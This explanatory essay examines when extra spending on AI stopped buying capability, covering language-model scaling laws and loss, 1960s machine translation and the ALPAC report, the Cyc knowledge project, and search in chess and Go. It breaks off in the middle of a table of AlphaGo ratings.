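# Where returns to spending on AI have broken down

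## From money to capability: scaling laws and what counts as a breakdown

Returns to spending on artificial intelligence (AI) are the capability developers gain from additional money, computation or data. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, these returns have been regular enough since about 2020 that developers can forecast part of the improvement before they pay for it. But for some periods, more spending on a particular method bought little or no further improvement, as with machine translation in the 1960s and OpenAI's pretraining (the first stage of training a model) between 2023 and 2025. Such periods can end. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the AI evaluation group METR that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022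 through 2025.

In AI, each additional dollar buys less capability than the one before, even when nothing has gone wrong. This makes an ordinary slowdown easy to mistake for a breakdown, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how money turns into capability.

### The steps between spending and capability

A developer spends money on chips and on the buildings, power and networks needed to run them. The chips do the calculations for training, but only part of their theoretical maximum speed goes into useful training work, a share engineers call hardware utilisation. More calculation and data produce a model that makes fewer errors in predicting text. Such a model is usually also better at tasks people want done, such as writing a program or answering a chemistry question.

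Returns can break down at any one of these steps even if the others work. Chips can sit idle until other chips send their results, training text can run short even when chips are plentiful, and a model's predictions can improve at the expected rate without impressing users.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these has happened. In November 2024, when press reports described disappointing new models at three leading AI companies, the pseudonymous writer Gwern listed possible explanations in comments on the economics site Econlib. The training runs might have crashed, or they might have run normally but the models learned less than expected. The data centres might have been too small for the planned increase in scale. The models might have predicted text as well as expected but stopped improving on tests, or done well on tests without becoming more useful. Gwern argued that each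 explanation had different implications for the future of AI, and that outsiders could not tell from second-hand reports which was right.

Each of the historical cases belongs mainly to one step. For example, network delays in very large clusters reduce how much useful calculation the chips do, and the shortage of human-written text limits the supply of data. Benchmark ceilings, where a test has no room left for higher scores, affect the measurement of the final result. In the oldest cases, the money went to people who wrote rules by hand, so the steps were different, but returns could still break down at one of them.

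### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Training then gradually changes the model's parameters, its many adjustable numbers, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the field's many other methods as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

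The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. If that probability is 25%, the loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. At 50% it would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a text it has not seen, and lower is better. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text split into tokens in the same way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this difficulty about comparisons between companies.

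Compute, the amount of calculation, has its own unit. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one addition. For the compute that a training run needs, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb that researchers still use:

C = 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The rule ignores some smaller items, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10%. For the paper's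 own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives roughly 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. A developer can therefore train many small, cheap models, fit a formula to their losses and use it to forecast the loss of a model far too expensive to train by trial and error. Such a formula is a scaling law. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

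L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss. E is the minimum loss, which is above zero because no reader, however good, can always predict a writer's next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from a model too small to hold all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to the results of more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

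With Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and most of that is the floor of 1.690. The table shows what happens if a developer keeps multiplying compute by ten and divides each increase evenly between a larger model and more text.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Reduction from the latest tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | – |
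| 10 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 0.04 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and gives a smaller improvement. These shrinking gains follow from the formula, so they don't count as a breakdown.

### How steeply returns diminish

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), calculates how much compute it takes to reduce loss. He starts from the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord reads the same millionfold increase off the original graph, where loss drops from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10^-7 to 10^-1 units. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow as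 a fixed power of what they want from it, but in practice that power is rarely higher than three. Here the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, which Ord defines as one divided by the loss, and he argues that few would call such a problem tractable.

Ord thinks better methods move developers along the curve faster but do not change this exponent. Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that compute for leading models has risen about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together, these increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, so Ord calls progress impressive per year, though unimpressive per dollar.

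The figure of a million also depends on measuring loss from zero. Ord's calculation uses the 2020 formula, which has no floor. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69, which reflects unpredictability in the text, so a developer that has reached a loss of 1.94 can never halve it, however much compute it uses. Measured from that floor, though, the loss that training can still remove falls from about 0.25 to 0.12 with a hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could be a significant gain in quality. Companies have already taken steps not far from a hundredfold. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord agrees that each step brought a very noticeable leap.

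The people building the models already expected diminishing returns. The 2020 paper states that its power laws imply them, and that the trends must level off at some point. When the economist Scott Sumner took diminishing returns to data as a reason for doubt about the pace of progress, Gwern replied in the Econlib comments that the returns "have always diminished, right from the start", and that developers had used the measured rate to plan their models.

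A more substantial reply is that loss is a poor measure of usefulness. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper from September 2025, argues this with simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake means failure, its chance of finishing H steps is p^H. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, yet it can finish tasks ten times as long. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. This is crude, because a model that notices its mistakes can do better and one that builds on them will do worse. It also doesn't show how much a given drop in loss improves accuracy per step. But it does show that even as gains in accuracy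 per step shrink, the length of task a model can finish can grow by larger and larger amounts.

OpenAI's own figures show the same pattern. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, a fall of about a sixth. The lower loss alone should not be credited for the mathematics, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, makes the same reservation but calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how large the omitted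 part is. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast at a fixed loss as they did for the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

Whether the gains are worth the money is a separate and less settled question. Ord allows that income from AI could grow much faster than the technical measures do. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* reads OpenAI as arguing that costs rise exponentially, but so does the value delivered. The participant notes that if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, then doubling the length of task a model can do would pay for at most a doubling of compute. But the participant finds that assumption implausibly simple, and asks for evidence on how value changes with capability.

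### What counts as a breakdown

If diminishing returns are normal, a breakdown has to mean that further spending buys much less improvement than the earlier trend predicted, no improvement, or a worse result. Gwern made the same distinction in 2024, arguing that the rumours about new models mattered because they hinted at a problem "above and beyond the predicted power law".

In the mildest form of breakdown, the curve flattens and the model improves less than forecast. If a developer started from Chinchilla and used ten times the compute, in the proportions given in the table, a loss of 1.86 would be an ordinary diminishing return, but a loss of 1.92 would be a breakdown even though the model had improved.

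Applying this test requires knowing how much compute went into a model, and outsiders often don't know. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. But their chart plots losses against release dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. That would help, because a slow period might mean that additional compute had stopped reducing losses, or only that OpenAI had not added much. Gwern had the same worry about GPT-5. Earlier generations had increased compute by closer to a hundred times, so a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should look only a little better.

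The forecast can also be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10^23 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to fail at or before that point. Progress continued past it, and GPT-4 used more than twenty times as much compute by Ord's figures. By then, Hoffmann and colleagues had revised the law and trained Chinchilla to test how to divide compute between model size and text.

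No comparable formula exists for the final step, from loss to performance on tasks. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A claim that returns have broken down at this step therefore rests on a looser comparison with past progress and deserves less confidence.

Sometimes extra spending makes the system worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) showed this on a small scale in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* by training models repeatedly on the same text. With 500 million distinct tokens and 10^19 FLOP, they used the standard formula to choose a model of 390 million parameters and eight passes through the text, and got a perplexity of 18.95 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). When they doubled the compute, the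 same formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and perplexity rose to 20.44 because the larger model had begun to memorise its training text at the expense of predicting new text. A model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for only three passes reached 17.73 with the same doubled compute, so the harm came from how the formula divided the compute between model size and passes.

Returns can also break down when money no longer buys more of an input, such as suitable chips or good text, even if the scaling law remains accurate. If a developer could get no more than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and kept enlarging the model, the formula's term for model size would shrink towards zero but its term for data would stay at 0.163, so no budget could bring the loss below about 1.85. With more text available, a tenfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.86, nearly as low as unlimited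 spending on model size alone.

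## Hand-written rules: machine translation before 1966 and the Cyc project

Before developers could improve AI systems by adding computation, they relied on expert labour. Linguists and programmers wrote the knowledge a system needed as individual rules, and a larger budget paid for more people to write more rules. The US government funded machine translation in this way from the 1950s until 1966. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a much longer attempt to write down common sense.

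### A demonstration with 250 words

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian sentences into English. The system had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration made the front pages and raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future, as the historian John Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The output was quite readable, with sentences such as "Calory content determines the quality of crude oil."

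Over the following decade, US agencies including the Department of Defense and the CIA spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work. By 1964 they wanted an outside opinion, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is the best-known account of what the spending produced.

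The systems combined a dictionary with hand-written grammar rules. A typist first put the Russian text into machine-readable form. The program looked up each word, worked out its role in the sentence from its ending and the words around it, and arranged the English words to fit. Many Russian words have several English translations, so the program needed a rule for choosing between them. Without one, it could only guess or print them all. In samples from an article on space biology, one company's system listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word *luk* means both. The Air Force's system chose a single translation more often, and turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics".

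The committee pointed out that the 1954 sentences were more readable than this output from ten years later. The early systems had translated simple or specially selected sentences, while the later ones had to translate a real scientific article. This made the 1954 demonstration a poor basis for a forecast, though it doesn't follow that the systems had got worse. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote in 1966 that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive".

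### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy called John finds his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Any reader picks the enclosure because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen, but dictionaries and grammars don't contain the sizes of boxes and pens.

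To solve this with rules, a programmer might start with one that chooses the writing tool whenever a word connected with writing appears nearby. This works for "The pen was in the inkstand", but Bar-Hillel noted that a method of this kind gets "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. A second rule might treat the pen as an enclosure whenever something is in it. That handles the box and the inkstand correctly but fails on "The ink was in the pen". An exception for liquids fixes that sentence but fails when rainwater collects in a playpen. Comparing sizes would work better, but somebody would have to enter the usual size of every object and make further exceptions for dolls' houses and fairy tales.

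Each repair can also break sentences that the earlier rules got right. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and a set of 1,000 contains 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Most of those pairs never apply to the same sentence, so the number of pairs is an upper limit on the work. Still, whoever writes the thousandth rule has 999 others to consider, up from nine for the tenth.

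Bar-Hillel thought early successes hid this rising cost. If every word in a twenty-word Russian sentence has two translations on average, the sentence can have tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that settles all but four of the words, and leaves three options for each of those, cuts the number to about eighty. The four remaining words are the hard ones, and Bar-Hillel called it an instance of the "80% fallacy" to think the work is nearly done at that point. The last 20% of a task can take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and a few per cent may remain out of reach.

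His colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts, because anyone who knows a room contains eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. They infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He recommended partial automation, with a human editor to finish the translation. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that a small but apparently growing minority thought the field had reached an impasse, despite its progress in hardware, programming and linguistics.

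### What ALPAC measured

In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations and had to employ people to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio used a machine translation system daily from February 1964, and that summer the system processed about 100,000 Russian words per working day. ALPAC compared this system with the alternatives.

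| Source of Russian-to-English translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | ALPAC's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Good |
| Machine output corrected by people | $36 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service (a government service using part-time translators) | $21.60 | Fair |
| Uncorrected machine output | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

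The figures for staff translators and corrected machine output leave out overheads, and the figure for machine output also leaves out the cost of the equipment. Later summaries simplify the comparison. Hutchins (2014), for example, says the committee concluded that machine translation was twice as expensive as human translation. In the table, corrected machine output is slightly cheaper than the Air Force's own translators and about 1.7 times as expensive as the cheapest human service. Experts also judged that service's translations to be better than the Air Force's.

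The Air Force system was also slow, taking 109 days on average to process a document, while an outside contractor took about 75 days for one of typical length. Correcting the text and assembling the final pages made up over 70% of the cost, so a faster computer would have saved little money.

Leaving the output uncorrected avoided most of these costs but made it harder to read. In one test, people reading uncorrected physics translations were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correction reduced the comprehension gap from 29% to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

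The committee used a simple formula to work out when the cheap version was worth having:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

S is the saving per 1,000 words, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the reading times in hours. The government service cost $21.60 and the machine cost $7.63, so the initial saving was $13.97. The committee assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, which added 0.08 hours per reader, or 80 cents at $10 an hour, so the saving disappeared at the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations, and the committee concluded that uncorrected output would lose a great deal of money.

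This result is less certain than it looks. If readers were only 21% slower, as in the physics test, the break-even point would be between 65 and 85 readers. The 175 copies may also mean fewer than 175 readers, since elsewhere in the report the committee worried about translations that nobody reads.

The committee's argument about demand was better supported. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, and the committee saw no reason to spend large sums mechanising such a small business.

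### The end of funding and the case against ALPAC

The report virtually ended machine translation research in the United States for more than a decade, according to *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001). Critics object that the committee judged a young science by whether it would soon save money. The report gives them some support. The committee accepted that agencies could fund research for its intellectual interest, but found that they had mostly paid for practical results, so it judged the work by that aim. It also gave little credit to rough, quick translation, although Hutchins notes that the disappointing output satisfied many recipients who needed information fast. At least one member had already decided against the field's main goal of fully automatic, high-quality translation. Oettinger (1963) had endorsed the outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and compared the idea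 to a vigorous weed.

But the committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, regardless of any foreseeable use in translation. In a statement published with the report, Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the average of about $2 million a year that agencies had spent over the previous decade. Officials had asked for the statement because they feared that the report, read alone, would end support for the whole subject. The risk was real because most funded research on language processing at the time was for full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996).

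The committee also liked cheaper uses of computers. At a German armed forces agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each document with their translations. In a test with four translators, those working without the list took 66% longer on average, and those using it made a third fewer errors. The computer only looked up terms and left their interpretation to the translator, so nobody had to write rules for the pen problem.

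### Cyc's bet on increasing returns

Cyc was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Lenat had previously written programs that used hand-written rules of thumb to search for new mathematical ideas. The programs made promising discoveries and then ran out of them, and he came to believe that they lacked general knowledge. Commercial expert systems of the time had a similar weakness. They could perform well in a narrow specialty but failed on problems their builders had not foreseen.

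Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to have staff spend about ten years encoding the contents of a one-volume encyclopedia and the common sense its writers took for granted, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. A program needs such facts to interpret a pair of sentences like "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." It has to infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news, using the fact that news about famous people travels. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, the work would take about 150 person-years.

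The plan relied on increasing returns. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and his colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the number would fall to about one for every ten articles. Staff would copy and edit existing entries, and the system would suggest analogies and fill in some details. Eventually Cyc would contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text and collect the rest by itself.

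Ten years later, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-entered assertions and 100,000 concepts. Lenat wrote that Cyc was moving towards the point where it could support learning from text, and he had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he expected volunteers on the internet to help bring the total to 100 million assertions by 2007, roughly the number he thought a typical person knows. The breakthrough he repeatedly predicted never came. Cyc reached about 30 million assertions over its whole history, after $200 million in spending and 2,000 person-years of work, according to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025).

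### Where the cost of exceptions went

These totals do not show the fall in output per worker that would be expected if each new Cyc rule took more work to reconcile with the old ones. Staff had entered about 10,000 assertions per person-year by 1995, and the average for the whole project is about 15,000. The count is a crude measure, as Lenat warned, because one general rule about occupations could replace a million statements such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers". Later entries may also have been easier, since many concerned a particular customer's business.

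Much of the work of reconciling facts in Cyc went into organizing them by context. One of Cyc's assertions was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is wrong during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can't see noses either. Lenat's team first put all its assertions into one pool, and later had to label each with the contexts in which it held. Moving an assertion to another context then meant bringing along any assumptions that the two contexts did not share. The labels kept contradictory assertions apart, but someone had to choose the right context. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and choosing one could take a trained specialist several minutes.

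At first, Cyc's builders also gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. They had to adjust digits far past the decimal point to make one rule slightly stronger than another, which became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team later replaced most of the numbers with defaults and statements that one assertion was more likely than another.

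Drawing conclusions from so many assertions was difficult too. A general-purpose reasoning program was too slow, so the developers wrote others for particular kinds of problem. Cyc had two in 1986, 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the team switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it. Cyc could make the kind of inference in Bar-Hillel's example of the chairs, but making such inferences quickly across all of common sense required much more engineering by hand.

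The finished parts were useful. A 1995 prototype could flag personnel records in which employees appeared to have been hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request in English, and the system was meant to give its logical reasons for each patient it selected. But the project needed new medical knowledge and a new interface, so it was still far from the planned system, which would teach itself by reading.

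Lenat's forecast was also hard to refute. The 1985 plan said that if Cyc failed to improve other programs, it might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". On that view, a lack of results at one million assertions, or even ten million, did not rule out success at a larger number. The plan gave no measured trend, such as a scaling law fitted to small models, from which to estimate where the threshold lay.

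### Learning the rules from text

Better rule-based methods revived machine translation in the 1980s and produced operational systems, as Hutchins describes in *Machine Translation*. The larger change came when developers stopped writing most of the rules. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, to estimate by computer how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one. More translated text improved the estimates without requiring a linguist to write another exception. Neural networks replaced these statistical systems in the 2010s, and Google Translate began switching in 2016. Learning also displaced hand-tuned methods in Go.

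Training adjusts all of a neural network's parameters together to fit a very large number of examples, so people don't have to reconcile the exceptions themselves or check the thousandth rule against the other 999. It requires a lot of data and computation instead, but these were much easier to increase than the number of trained specialists.

Learned systems also settled an old argument over whether a machine could work out the meaning of "pen" from context. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy, arguing that those words help only a reader who already understands the world. In 1995 Lenat used nearly the same sentence about the pen and wrote that statistics do not resolve such questions. Language models now resolve them routinely, after training on text that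 contains much indirect information about boxes and playpens. Bar-Hillel and Lenat were right that the machine needed knowledge of the world, but they underestimated how much of it a machine could extract from text.

Cyc's defenders make a similar distinction between its aim and its method. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023) agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that useful AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but treats the way to encode it as a separate question. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, argues in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques from the project, such as ways to represent context and to reason at scale, have since affected most people's lives. This influence is hard to measure, and it is a much smaller return than Lenat had forecast. Near the end of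 his life, Lenat proposed building a common-sense engine like Cyc into large language models. Cyc would then supplement systems that had learned from text, but the original plan was for hand-entered knowledge to make such learning possible.

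## Deeper search in chess and Go

While Cyc's staff wrote rules by hand, the builders of chess programs could improve them by buying faster computers. A faster machine can look further ahead before it moves. Chess programs improved so steadily with speed that engineers could estimate years in advance how fast a machine would need to be to match the world champion. In the board game Go, the same method gave poor results for decades, and no program beat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start until 2015.

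### What another move of lookahead costs

A chess program considers its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. These moves form a game tree. Each level of the tree is one move by one player, called a ply. At the deepest level it has time to reach, the program scores every position, for example by adding up the pieces each side has left. It then works back to the first move, assuming that both players choose what is best for them.

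The computation a search needs depends on the branching factor b, the number of legal moves in a typical position. A search of d plies ends in about b^d positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten moves at every turn, where four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to a million. In chess b is about 35, so 12 plies lead to roughly 3 × 10^18.

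Programs can skip most of these positions, because once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. In the best case, this method, alpha-beta pruning, reduces the growth in compute for each extra ply from a factor of b to about the square root of b, which is 5.9 for chess. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), a paper by the builders of IBM's chess computer, reports an average factor of six in practice. Searching one ply deeper takes about six times as much compute at any depth, so steady gains in depth require exponential growth in compute.

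Players measure strength by Elo rating, in which only the difference between two players matters. If one player has a rating D points higher than the other, that player's expected share of the points (with a draw counting as half) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%, whether the players are beginners or champions. Chess and Go ratings come from separate groups of players, so a rating of 2,000 in one game can't be compared with a rating of 2,000 in the other.

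### From Belle to Deep Blue

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a special-purpose chess machine that searched about eight plies. In 1982 it became the first computer to play at the level of a US national master. To measure how much search depth mattered, Thompson had Belle play against copies of itself that searched less deeply. In the first experiment, with depths of three to eight plies, each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In the second, with depths of four to nine, it added 217. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists similar tests of four later programs, which gained between 195 and 232 points per ply.

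Researchers disagreed about whether the gain shrank at greater depths. Hsu and colleagues thought Belle's gains tapered off seriously beyond eight plies, but noted that this did not happen with the faster machines built afterwards. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) pointed out that deeper search brought declining gains in Othello and checkers. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) argued that the apparently constant gain in chess was misleading and came from peculiarities of the game and its programs.

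The early experiments were too small to show whether the gains from deeper search shrink as depth increases. Belle's matches had only 20 games each. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, a version that scores 75% in such a match could have a real advantage of anything from about 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6. A seven-ply version was 169 points stronger than a six-ply one, but a 12-ply version was only 84 points stronger than an 11-ply one. The deeper version lost about a tenth of its games at nearly every depth, but its win rate fell from 56% at the smallest depth to 36% at the greatest as more games were drawn.

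Returns in chess diminish slowly with depth. If each extra ply multiplied Fritz's compute by six, as it did Belle's, then the gain per ply halved while compute rose nearly 8,000-fold.

IBM's engineers planned on the rating gain from deeper search continuing. In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat their earlier machine, Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions per second. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher, and Hsu and colleagues added another 200 because he had studied the machine's games. They estimated that making up 550 points would take three more plies. Each ply requires six times the speed, so three require 216 times the speed, or about 150 million positions per second.

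Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. It used 480 chess chips and averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, as Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue*. In three minutes it could search every line about 12 plies deep, and some lines much further. The forecast was very close, though six games are too few to show that Deep Blue and Kasparov were equally strong.

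The evaluation function, the part of the system that scores positions, had also changed. A year earlier, a version that searched 50 to 100 million positions per second had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2. At Belle's rate, doubling the speed is worth a little under 80 points. Between the matches, the team decided that the search was good enough and, according to Campbell and colleagues, spent the vast majority of its time on the evaluation function. They increased the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to more than 8,000.

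The same difficulty affects the best-known estimate of how much compute improves chess programs. Neil Thompson of MIT (not the Thompson who built Belle) and colleagues compared the ratings of chess programs since 1957 with the number of positions each could search. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rating 242 points higher, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Belle's gain of 200 points from a sixfold increase is equivalent to about 257 points for a tenfold one, so the two estimates are close. But programmers were also improving their methods over those decades, so the 88% does not measure how much of the improvement came from compute. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 personal computer.

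### Why the method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 board, each trying to surround more territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply would multiply the number of positions to examine by about 16. Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, enough to cover at most eight or nine plies of Go.

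That would be a handicap, but Belle had reached master level in chess with eight plies. The greater problem was scoring the positions where the search stopped. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate. In Go the stones are all alike, and the value of a group depends on whether the opponent can capture it, which may not become clear until dozens of moves later. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers had believed a good scoring function for Go was out of reach. Without one, a deeper search mostly gives the program more bad guesses to choose from. Guid and Bratko ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that in chess, too, how returns diminished with depth depended partly on the quality of the scoring function.

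In 2006 programmers found a way to avoid scoring unfinished positions, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program quickly plays a game from the current position to its end, with partly random moves, and records who won, which is easy to determine in a finished game of Go. After thousands of playouts, it has a winning percentage for each move it has tried. It gives more playouts to the moves that are doing well, plus some to moves it has rarely tried, so the search tree grows deepest along the most promising lines.

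Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, describe how their program MoGo became the first to reach master level on a 9 × 9 board. Silver and colleagues later held a tournament on the full board. GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, was rated 431. The Monte Carlo program Pachi was rated 1,298, and Crazy Stone, the strongest of the commercial ones, 1,929. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one, but at the rate measured for chess, the extra processors would account for only about 360 of the 1,500 points between them.

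Monte Carlo programs remained much weaker than professionals. Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues wrote in *The grand challenge of computer Go* (2012) that the programs were beginning to challenge top players, but three years later Crazy Stone was still nearly 1,000 rating points below Fan Hui, the European champion. In theory the method approaches perfect play as the number of playouts grows. But these fast, partly random games often misjudge a position, and correcting the error can take an enormous number of them. MoGo's developers had already tried running it on a supercomputer in 2008.

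### Learning which moves to search

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. It kept the Monte Carlo search and added two neural networks. The policy network directed the search towards a few plausible moves out of the 250. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, which made it the scoring function that researchers had thought out of reach. DeepMind trained it on positions from 30 million games that the program had played against itself. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a playout.

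Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing the others. All these versions had five seconds per move on the same machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
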